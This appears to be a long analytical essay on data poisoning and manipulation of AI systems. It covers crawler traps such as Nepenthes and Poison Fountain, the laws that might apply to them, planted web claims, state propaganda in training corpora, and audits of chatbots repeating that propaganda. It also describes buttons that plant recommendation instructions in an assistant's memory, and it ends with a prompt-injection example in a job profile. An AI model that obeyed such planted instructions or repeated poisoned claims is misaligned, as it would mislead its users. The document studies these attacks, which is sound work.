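Nepenthes is a crawler trap that a programmer using the name Aaron B released in January 2025. Its pages load slowly, and their links lead only to more generated pages. A site owner can also fill the pages with text that sounds normal for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. OSnews quotes the project's hope that this text will end up "accelerating model collapse", the decline of models that train on too much machine-generated material.

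In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B says site owners can use the maze defensively, by surrounding their real pages with so many generated ones that a crawler probably won't find the real ones, or offensively, to try to waste as much of an AI company's computing power and storage as possible.

The company can limit this waste by capping the number of requests its crawler makes to each site. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran a crawler on a similar trap called Iocaine and on an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, it still had 5,053 addresses to visit when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests. A crawler with a sensible cap would still lose some time and storage in a trap, but it wouldn't run forever.

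AI Labyrinth, which Cloudflare's customers can switch on for free, is a more cautious design. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that the system adds hidden links to a site when it suspects a bot of ignoring a request not to crawl. The links lead to AI-written pages of scientific facts unrelated to the site. Cloudflare chose accurate material to avoid spreading misinformation, though a language model can still get facts wrong. It also tells search engines not to index the pages. Cloudflare uses visits to the pages to identify bots, since people are unlikely to follow several hidden links in a row.

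Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, supplies text and code that look normal but contain errors. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project gives site owners links to hide in their pages for crawlers to follow. The project says on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

| Design | What the crawler collects | Main cost to the crawler's owner | Does it still work if developers discard the pages? |
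|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Endless linked pages, some with senseless text | Wasted time and storage | Yes, as a way to protect a site |
| AI Labyrinth | Accurate but irrelevant pages | Wasted time, and Cloudflare learns to recognise the bot | Yes |
| Poison Fountain | Plausible text and code with errors | A worse model, or the work of cleaning the data | No |

### Evidence of exposure

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how common these tools are and how far their output gets. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, searched them for known tools and actions against AI, and used a language model to sort the results. This left 3,312 posts about concrete actions, of which 151 (4.6%) involved data poisoning. The team counted most posts about Nightshade separately, as image cloaking.

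These numbers measure discussion, and a post counted as an action even if its writer only asked how to use a tool. The search also missed most actions that didn't involve a named tool. The team read 465 whole threads about nine of the tools and found 57 in which someone claimed to have deployed one. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit community, so interest in it also depends heavily on one person.

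The researchers then checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output by hand. They found defects in 109 of 164 code samples, or 66.5%, such as broken logic and misuse of real programming functions. The prose had defects too, including an article about a baseball team called the Fort Worth Astros, which doesn't exist. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it doesn't show how much worse the code is than real code, which also contains bugs.

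Despite these defects, 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the public curation pipeline for StarCoder2, a code dataset and model family, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The pipeline checks the form of code, not whether it works. But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so the bad code would reach it only if someone uploaded it to one, which is harder to defend than leaving text on one's own site. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose survived, depending on which of three public pipelines the team used, while no more than 6.7% of the pages the team generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine did.

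Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from these tools in Common Crawl's public archives for January to June 2026. The documents came from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Nepenthes produced 495 of them, a trap on a blogger's website produced 55, and Poison Fountain produced 14. The tools' developers ran all three addresses. The researchers also looked for a Poison Fountain site run by someone else and found no record of it in Common Crawl.

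The team also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, after searching more than 443 million of its documents. The version they searched stops at June 2025, so it couldn't contain anything from Poison Fountain.

The study therefore shows that a developer could unknowingly train on this material. It doesn't show that any model became worse, because Zhang and colleagues trained no models and could not test AI companies' private filters. Fourteen documents are also a negligible share of Common Crawl's archive. The backdoors planted with 250 documents don't show that Poison Fountain harms models either, because those documents all taught the same response to one trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary.

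Damage would also be hard to trace. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so a developer can't find it by searching a corpus for copies of known samples and has to rely on records of where each page came from. The lack of reported damage is therefore only weak evidence that there hasn't been any.

### Protecting one's own site

The volunteer might call her generated pages self-help, a way to protect her rights without going to court. Bick (2024) describes "Poisoning AI" as a legal self-help technique, but he means modifying an AI algorithm so that it produces particular errors, not feeding false text to someone else's crawler.

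Self-help is justified only if there is a wrong to prevent. A crawler that reads open pages probably commits no federal crime, and a US court has held that robots.txt does not control access to a site. The volunteer has a stronger case if the crawler slows her server down. According to 404 Media, Anthropic's crawler visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in one day. Traffic like that could make a small site unusable, which is the kind of harm that trespass to chattels covers.

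The site owner's response must also be proportionate, and false text is difficult to justify by that standard. Her server has to recognise a crawler before it can send it special pages, and once it has done so it can simply block the crawler. Cloudflare argues that a block alerts the crawler's operator, who may then disguise the bot. That is a fair reason to use decoys, but decoys can be accurate, like the pages about biology in Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth. Making them false adds punishment or deterrence, because accurate pages don't harm a developer's model.

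Whether a trap is proportionate also depends on which crawlers it catches. Cloudflare shows its decoys only to suspected scrapers and lets verified crawlers browse normally. Nepenthes is less selective. Zhang and colleagues found that the robots.txt file on its public site left the maze open, so even a crawler that followed the file could enter. Poison Fountain's address returned generated text for every request, including those for robots.txt, so a crawler could not check there whether it was allowed in. The volunteer would have a better defence if her robots.txt file barred all crawlers from the maze, since only those that ignored the file would enter.

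*Katko v. Briney*, a case about a trap in an empty farmhouse, is a useful comparison. Over about ten years of break-ins, the owners boarded up the windows, put up "no trespass" signs, and finally wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, lost part of his leg. In 1971, a majority of the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld his award of $30,000. It quoted a legal treatise's rule that an owner can't do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what would be unlawful in person. Under that rule, a warning sign doesn't make a deadly trap lawful.

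Suppose an AI company sent an employee to the volunteer's door instead of a crawler. She could turn him away, take all afternoon to answer him, or hand him a leaflet about biology. It would be much harder to defend giving him wiring instructions she knew were dangerous if she also knew he would publish them. By this comparison, a maze or an irrelevant decoy is acceptable, but plausible false instructions are not.

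But the comparison has limits. The rule in *Katko* exists because human safety matters more than property, and a crawler can't be physically injured. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) likewise covers only traps that a person is meant to spring and that could seriously injure that person. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, applies the case to security robots, a closer match because a robot can hurt an intruder. Katko had also broken into a building, while a crawler requests pages that the server then delivers.

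Another difference counts against Poison Fountain. The shotgun could injure only someone who opened the bedroom door, but Poison Fountain's faulty code can reach a programmer who has never visited the volunteer's site and doesn't know that a model trained on that site.

### Poisoning as bargaining power

Some defenders of poisoning care less about protecting one site than about the power of technology companies. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that these companies need data that the public generates. A group can therefore influence a company by harming its technology, threatening to do so, or helping a competitor. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data, for example by leaving a platform, whereas in data poisoning they keep supplying data but make it misleading, for example by giving false ratings so that a recommendation system promotes the wrong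 products.

The public has some interest in such campaigns. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's technology as a protest, and 30% said they were already doing so. Most of them would probably find it easier to leave a platform than to poison a model.

Poisoning can work as bargaining only if the group doing it wants something the company can give and is able to stop once it gets that. Poison Fountain meets neither condition. According to Landymore, a member of the project told The Register that nobody can stop the technology's advance and said, "What's left is weapons." On Hacker News, one commenter compared the project to copy protection, in which companies that pay get real data and companies that steal get poison. Another replied that the project presents AI itself as the threat on its website,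 and the purpose stated there supports this reading.

Publishers could set clearer terms by offering clean text at a stated price, but they would still have trouble ending the harm. While a union can call off a strike the day the employer agrees to its demands, poisoned pages remain in public archives, where even developers that have paid may collect them.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a lawful way to organise the bargaining. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a journalist or researcher acting alone has little power to demand payment. Under the proposal, many of them would let a trusted organisation negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting on their behalf. Governments would have to make clear that such joint bargaining doesn't break competition law.

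The group's power would come from withholding its work, so the plan fails if companies can take the work anyway. The best argument for poisoning as a bargaining tactic is that it makes unlicensed copies less trustworthy. But passwords or other technical barriers would also give companies a reason to pay, without exposing anyone to false information.

### Poisoning as civil disobedience

In Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), three academics at Monash University in Australia accept that poisoning may be illegal, but argue that it may be a justified form of protest if governments let AI companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work. They compare it to Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a segregated bus, and to hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. They also cite the philosopher John Rawls, who considered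 civil disobedience a stabilising force in a constitutional system.

Rawls's definition of civil disobedience is too narrow to support this argument. In *A Theory of Justice*, he describes it as a public, nonviolent act that appeals to the majority's sense of justice, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks acted openly, and the police arrested her. Poison Fountain announces its purpose, but it asks site owners to hide its links and tries to make AI systems fail whether or not it persuades anyone.

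The salted sugar is a better comparison, and it also shows what is wrong with the tactic, because the hotel's guests, not its owner, taste the salt. At least they notice immediately, whereas someone who copies faulty code from a chatbot may not discover the error until the program fails. The Monash academics acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

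TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that the victims could include hospitals and banks, whose systems may have narrower datasets and fewer security checks than the famous chatbots. It gives no example, but the concern is reasonable because someone who poisons the open web can't choose who collects the false text. A university laboratory that relies on public filters may be more exposed than the large companies the protest targets.

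As with Nightshade, the companies' share of the blame doesn't justify harming their users. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising an author's writing style, defends poisoning as a response to unequal ownership of data and violations of privacy, but rejects "vigilantism". Its argument is more convincing for disguising one's own writing than for publishing false facts, because readers don't depend on style for accurate information.

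### A declared purpose as evidence of intent

Political arguments for poisoning can become evidence in court. The CFAA's main damage offence requires intent to cause damage, which is usually hard to prove from a web page. But Poison Fountain's website uses the word "damage", and the member who spoke to The Register said that poisoning attacks "compromise the cognitive integrity of the model", which is close to the statute's definition of damage as impaired integrity. The First Amendment wouldn't keep these statements out of a trial, because the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use a defendant's speech to prove intent.

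Broken code served only to keep bots busy might not meet NIST's security definition of poisoning, but given the declaration, whoever runs Poison Fountain is clearly an adversary in NIST's sense.

Poison Fountain's declared purpose doesn't prove the other elements of the crime. Nobody has yet shown that the project damaged a model, so a prosecutor would have to charge an attempt. Running a public feed of faulty code is probably a serious enough step to count as one, but the defence could argue that crawlers came and took the text. Under the British offence, a declared purpose matters less because recklessness is enough.

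Each defendant's own intent matters in law. Aaron B warns on his website that Nepenthes is "deliberately malicious code", and Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that he hopes to do as much damage as possible. If the volunteer installed Nepenthes after reading the warning, she knew what it could do, but she may only have wanted to keep bots away from her guides. Cloudflare openly says it wants AI Labyrinth to waste crawlers' resources, but that aim alone is not enough to establish the offence, because wasting resources does not necessarily impair them.

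Claiming to have meant no harm may not help a defendant whose design contradicts the claim. Edward Briney testified that he "did not intend to injure anyone", but he had aimed a loaded shotgun at the height of a person's legs. Justice Larson, who dissented, thought the jury should have decided whether the owners meant to shoot intruders or only to frighten them. A jury could similarly doubt a site owner who claimed to want only less traffic but had served bots subtly wrong code instead of simply blocking them.

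### Sites that link to Poison Fountain

A site can be connected to Poison Fountain in several ways. A news site may link to the project so that readers can see what it is. The volunteer may hide a link that only crawlers will follow. She may also go beyond linking and set her server to fetch text from Poison Fountain and send it to crawlers as if it were her own page.

In US criminal law, a person who helps someone else commit a crime can be as guilty as the main offender, but only if they intended to help. The news site has no such intent. A hidden link is much stronger evidence of intent, because it has no use for human readers. The volunteer's responsibility is greatest if her own server delivers the text. She couldn't easily excuse herself by saying she didn't know what it contained, because she would have agreed to publish whatever Poison Fountain's developer chose. The developer announced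 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any action by site owners.

*Corley*, the case about software for unlocking DVDs, offers some guidance on links. The trial judge also barred Corley from linking to other sites that offered the program. To protect ordinary links, the judge required proof that the person linking knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread the program. The Second Circuit upheld this part of the order too.

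A journalist who links to Poison Fountain would not meet that test, because the link is meant to inform readers. Someone who hides a link for crawlers might meet the purpose requirement, but would have a good argument that Poison Fountain's conduct is not unlawful. Copyright law expressly bans offering programs that break digital locks, but no US statute expressly bans offering faulty text to crawlers. The person who hid the link would therefore be guilty of helping only if Poison Fountain's own conduct, or an attempt at it, broke the CFAA.

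A developer that sued over the link would also need to show that its crawler had followed it. The crawler's logs might record this. But if the developer took the text from a public archive, it may be unable to tell which of many sites led the archive's crawler to it.

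## Judging search manipulation, planted claims and propaganda

A publisher can change a chatbot's answers with an ordinary web article, without using a crawler trap or a hidden link. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results) were repeating his ranking, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

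Schneier (2026) quotes Germain's account under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but Germain's article almost certainly reached the chatbots through retrieval rather than training, because developers take months to turn crawled pages into a released model. Some answers had noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. This also suggests retrieval, because editing a page can't change an already trained model.

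In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a second invented article, about traffic officers who are good at hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for the topic during the recording, and Google's AI Overview gave an answer based on his site. A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take his hot-dog title with an article of her own and failed. Germain thinks his page had an advantage because by then other pages mentioned it, including his BBC article, which said the claim was false.

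Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* calls the stunt "a modern SEO trick". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means helping a page rank higher in search results. Almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page could dominate the subject. The woman with the kettle might find this harder, because a search for a popular kettle would also return reviews and the manufacturer's site.

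The label affects what anyone should do about the page. Google can stop using Germain's article without retraining a model, and the AI Act's definition of data poisoning doesn't cover it. In Beijing Youth Daily's *The Information Contest behind an AI Recommendation* (2026), Lian Yunbo of a Chinese state research institute makes the same distinction and compares retrieval to giving the model a reading room that someone has stocked in advance.

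### From clear writing to networks of fake sites

Companies now pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing material so that AI systems cite or recommend a product. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Google's spam policies are a useful guide to where GEO becomes abuse, because Google has spent years distinguishing pages that deserve a high rank from pages whose owners cheat to get one. The table applies these policies to a kettle maker.

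| Practice | What the kettle maker does | Google's spam policies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear writing | States the price, capacity and safety tests in plain words | No objection |
| Paid placement | Pays a newspaper to run an article with links to its shop | Spam, unless the links carry a tag that stops them from improving its rank |
| Hidden text | Puts white praise on a white background | Spam |
| Search cloaking | Shows search engines a safety guide and people a sales page | Spam, if it aims to manipulate rankings and mislead users |
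| Fake reviews | Invents 200 satisfied customers | No specific rule, though those on fraud and mass-produced pages may apply |
| Network of sites | Has software write 40 "independent" kettle sites | Spam |

The policies make exceptions for practices that look similar but serve readers. Google doesn't count text as hidden if it is there for a blind visitor's screen reader, even though nothing else can detect it. A newspaper with a paywall isn't cloaking if it shows Google the same article it shows subscribers.

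In May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it applied existing rules to AI answers without creating new ones. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google may act against a site that uses spam tactics to get its brand into those answers.

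Germain's article used only one technique from the table, plain writing, but it fits the new wording because he wrote it to make AI systems repeat a falsehood. The word "manipulate" is harder to apply to honest companies. A kettle maker that rewrites a true page so that chatbots will quote it also wants to influence their answers, and Google has to decide when that becomes manipulation. Accuracy isn't enough to rule it out, since a page stuffed with accurate keywords can still be spam.

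Google can lower a page's rank or remove it from results. This penalty needs less proof than a fine or a conviction because it is milder. The penalty can also vary by region. If a newspaper hosts someone else's article mainly to exploit the newspaper's high rank, Google may demote the article only for users outside the European Economic Area. None of these rules governs ChatGPT's search or the contents of a training corpus.

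Flattering lists that companies publish on their own sites are harder to classify. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's own list that ranked the company first about 44% of the time. Someone who visits a kettle maker's site can see who wrote "The ten best kettles" and discount it, but a chatbot may repeat the ranking without saying who wrote it. The chatbot's answer can then be misleading even if the page misleads none of its visitors.

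### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence every later answer that an AI assistant gives a particular user. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary but also tells it to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

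Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The researchers counted attempts, so the figures don't measure how many users' assistants changed their recommendations. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier.

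The word "poisoning" should again be used carefully, because the model's parameters don't change. The planted text affects only one user, who can delete it from the assistant's saved memories. But these companies did more than publish a page for others to find. A visitor who clicked the button unknowingly sent the company's instruction to their own account, which makes this closer to a push. The CFAA's damage offence fits this better than it fits a false web page, because the instruction alters someone else's saved data. A consumer regulator would have a simpler case, since the companies offered a summary and hid what else the button does.

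### State propaganda in training data

Governments have reasons to want both routes. The Pravda network, which shares only its name with the Soviet newspaper, is a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, states that the network had more than 190 sites when a French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and that it published over 3.6 million articles that year. Researchers call the suspected purpose "LLM grooming", which means publishing claims on a large scale so that language models will absorb them.

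In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, which looked for evidence of propaganda in training data. The team searched Common Crawl's archive for pages from known propaganda operations. It then gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta released without post-training, and checked whether the model continued with the rest of the article.

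| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 on supposed US-Ukrainian biological weapons work | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A press release from the Chinese state channel CGTN about a documentary | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
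| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public-relations firms | Empty pages, in the sample checked | No |
| The English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Mostly untestable |

The Glassbridge articles were missing because Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the code that loads them. The web advertisements that Graf and colleagues looked for were missing for the same reason. The Pravda material was untestable because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024, so nearly all of the 40,000 arrived in the following year.

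DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is stronger than its results support. A model that completes an article word for word has almost certainly trained on that article or a copy of it, but this doesn't show that the model presents the article's claims as true when a user asks about them. DFRLab takes the failure to reproduce Reliable Russian News text as a sign that material in Common Crawl doesn't always reach a model, but a model can learn from a page without memorising it.

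The Pravda pages are also a small share of what developers collect. If all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl of about 2.16 billion pages, they would have been about one page in 54,000 before any filtering. They could matter more on a subject that few other sites cover, or in a language with little text online. DFRLab expects both effects but hasn't measured them.

The CGTN release best shows that state-linked text in a corpus isn't automatically poison. A broadcaster announced a real documentary through a commercial press-release service, as thousands of companies do each week. The timing was political, just before a summit that the US president was hosting, but governments and campaigners everywhere time their announcements this way.

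Pravda looks more deliberate. DFRLab attributes Pravda's spread through Common Crawl partly to a robots.txt file and a site map that make its pages easy for crawlers to find. Most commercial sites do the same to get into search results, so this is weak evidence of a plan to poison models. The huge volume of articles is better evidence, especially if few people read them.

Propaganda can also reach a corpus through sites its publisher doesn't run. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda pages as sources. A developer that blocks every Pravda address would still collect those Wikipedia articles. The contributors may not have known who ran the pages.

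### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Audits of chatbots test what users see. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to the network's effect on training data. But when a chatbot can search the web, an audit of its answers can't show whether it learned a claim in training or just looked it up.

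Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to call it disinformation. They ran their own test with 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard. Later audits include Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, whose figures appear in The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, and a study by the British think tank Demos, which InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises. The two newest are GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, and Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*

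| Audit | Questions | Answers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mostly narrow questions based on false claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 prompts on the war in Ukraine, in five languages | Four chatbots' answers | Nearly 20% cited Russian state-controlled outlets |
| Demos | Claims from a Russian foundation under EU sanctions | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim, and 52% rebutted it |
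| GDI | Claims that mainstream news hardly covers | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral's model did so in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Both figures are still well above Greene and Shapiro's, so the difference in counting explains only part of the gap.

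The choice of questions probably explains most of the rest. GDI deliberately asked about data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. One question was whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. It hadn't, so no mainstream outlet had reported a capture, and a search returned mostly Russian state media. Mistral's model was asked eight times and gave four kinds of answer, from saying it had found no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

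Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Selecting questions that are likely to produce bad answers pushes the figure upwards, but a small sample by itself only makes it less certain. Their sample is by far the largest and the best guide to questions about Ukraine in general, while GDI's is more relevant for learning what happens when nobody has published a correction. Neither team knows how often real users ask such questions.

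The audits also show that citing propaganda sites and supporting false claims are separate problems. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini supported false claims most often but never cited Pravda, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot. GDI found something similar when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list reduced the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one, but barely changed how many answers agreed with the claim. Other sites may have carried the same claims, though 34 answers are too few to be sure.

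Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable information explain the Pravda citations better than deliberate grooming does. The two explanations are compatible, because a gap explains why a false page succeeds but not why someone wrote it. Germain created a gap by choosing a subject that no one else had written about, and a propagandist can do the same by inventing an event.

### Laws against deceptive marketing

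Advertising and competition laws already apply to many planted claims. The test is whether a statement misleads people, so nobody has to prove that a model changed or that a crawler had permission, which are the hardest problems in a poisoning case.

In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a business sue over false statements of fact in commercial advertising, including a competitor's statements about the business's goods. If the woman with the kettle worked for a rival and posted the recall notice to promote its products, the manufacturer could use this law. It would still have to show that the notice was likely to harm its business, but it could count harm from shoppers who read her page directly as well as from those who asked a chatbot. If she acted out of a private grudge, her page wouldn't be advertising, and the manufacturer would have to rely on trade libel.

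The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices without waiting for a competitor to sue. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has barred businesses from, among other things, writing or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI software. The rule also bars a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. Fines can exceed $50,000 per knowing violation.

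The 200 invented customers and the 40 "independent" kettle sites would both break that rule, whether or not any chatbot used them. The kettle maker's own list of the ten best kettles probably wouldn't, provided the page clearly names the company and the facts are true. If a chatbot then leaves out the company's name, it is unclear how the law would apply, because the company disclosed its interest and the chatbot's provider removed the disclosure.

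Planted claims about people can also lead to defamation suits. In the Demos study, Mistral's model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. Officials named in such a story could sue its publisher, but a judgment against an organisation in Russia would be hard to enforce.

### Chinese action against manipulated answers

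China has gone furthest in applying existing competition law to AI answers. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme showed a man in the GEO business inventing a fitness bracelet with impossible features. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), he used software to produce more than ten false articles, and within days two AI models ranked the bracelet highly. TechRepublic's *China Probe* quotes him as saying people in his industry "are basically poisoning" AI. Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) reports that regulators then issued warnings.

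The first penalties were small. In October, IT Home's *Planting Advertisements in AI* (2026) reported that Shenzhen's market regulator had fined a GEO company 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, for inventing rankings in bulk. DoNews' *Shenzhen GEO Company Fined* (2026) adds that the regulator treated this as false publicity under China's unfair-competition law and that a district of Beijing had already brought a similar case. An AI system wrote the DoNews item, so a lawyer should check those details against the decision. In December, Southern Metropolis Daily's *Company Fined for “Feeding AI False Information”* (2026) reported a fine for similar conduct.

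In *Clarifying the Boundary between GEO “Optimisation” and “Poisoning”*, Chen and Zhu (2026) set out how the law should separate optimisation from poisoning. Chen directs a competition-law research centre at Nankai University, where Zhu also works. They consider generative engine optimisation (GEO) lawful in itself, even if a company publishes true information many times. They argue that a regulator should look at whether the content is true, whether readers can recognise it as promotion, whether the company spread it by fair means, and whether it misleads consumers or harms competition.

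Chen and Zhu argue that a regulator pursuing a company over invented rankings or invented expert tests doesn't have to prove that any AI system cited the material or that the material fooled a buyer. The case therefore doesn't fail if a chatbot recommends the product in one test and not the next, although the results may affect the size of the penalty. They would require more for a claim that the company disrupted the AI service itself, because a wrong citation doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has obstructed or damaged the service. It is similarly hard to call one false fact "damage" under the CFAA.

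Selective truth is the hardest case for Chen and Zhu. A company might publish hundreds of accurate pages about how fast its kettle boils and never mention that it doesn't last long, until chatbots give a one-sided picture. Chen and Zhu would examine the campaign as a whole, but they admit that linking it to a model's answers will depend on the evidence.

GEO companies' own records may supply that evidence. An industry insider told Beijing Youth Daily that these companies ask chatbots about a client before and after a campaign, and treat the client's appearance in the answers as proof that they delivered the service. A regulator can use these tests to see what the company intended and roughly what it achieved, without the developer's training data. But the tests can't rule out other causes, and a company may run a test several times and keep the best result.

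### Foreign-agent and sanctions law

Propaganda often falls outside consumer law because it sells nothing. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for foreign governments or other foreign principals to register with the Justice Department and label the material they distribute. The law applies whether or not the material is false, and it doesn't ban the material. If a foreign ministry secretly paid an American to run 40 news sites, that person could break the law even if the articles were accurate. The law doesn't apply to someone who spreads the same views without foreign direction.

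A label may not reach a chatbot's user. Text extraction can discard a notice at the top or bottom of a page, and a chatbot can summarise an article without mentioning who paid for it. The law is also hard to enforce against people who run their sites from abroad, as most state propagandists do.

EU sanctions go further, and since March 2022 have banned companies in the EU from broadcasting the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik or helping others to do so. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets. The ban applies to those who distribute the content, so the chatbot's provider may be at greater risk than the author. It is unclear whether quoting an RT article in an answer counts as distribution, particularly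 if the chatbot quotes it to correct it.

### Sincere campaigns and propaganda filters

Suppose a consumer charity believes that a kettle is dangerous, and 300 volunteers post its warning on their own sites in the same week. A rival company pays an agency to post the same warning on 300 sites with invented owners. A filter based on repeated wording, sudden volume and strong opinions would treat the two campaigns alike. The campaigns differ in who paid, whether the site owners exist and whether the people posting believe the warning, but these differences may not appear in the text.

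Political writing raises the same problem without any copying. The people who labelled search results for *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda, marked a passage as supporting a propaganda narrative because it argued, in part, that "Sanctions on Russia also harm the EU". An economist who opposes the invasion could write that sentence and be right. A developer who used this label to decide what counts as poison would remove some honest arguments along with the propaganda.

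Blocking pages by source avoids judging each opinion. The developers of TildeOpen removed Russian-language pages that came from a list of domains, including the Pravda network and others under EU sanctions. A developer can explain and check such a list more easily than a score for how propagandistic a text seems. *SWARM* criticises using a page's source as a shortcut for labelling its content, since a listed site can publish a correct weather report and an unlisted site can copy the listed site's false stories.

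Signs of how the material was produced are better evidence of a covert campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined a network of 84 websites and found that 50 had accidentally published parts of the instructions given to the AI system that wrote their articles. One article included a note confirming that it had described Putin positively. The volunteers' sites would not contain traces like these, although a volunteer who used a chatbot to polish the charity's warning might leave something similar.

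A developer can handle both kettle campaigns without deciding which is sincere. Removing duplicates reduces 300 identical warnings to one, whoever posted them, and doesn't require the developer to accuse anyone. But a regulator who wants to fine the rival needs the contract with the agency, records of the payments and the registration details of the sites.

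## Judging pages that give instructions to AI systems

A software engineer who is tired of automated job offers might add a line to her public profile asking any AI recruiter to include a recipe for flan. This is a mild form of prompt injection. If a recruiter's assistant reads the profile and drafts an email, the engineer may receive a job offer containing a recipe that the recruiter never asked for, even though she never accessed the recruiter's account.

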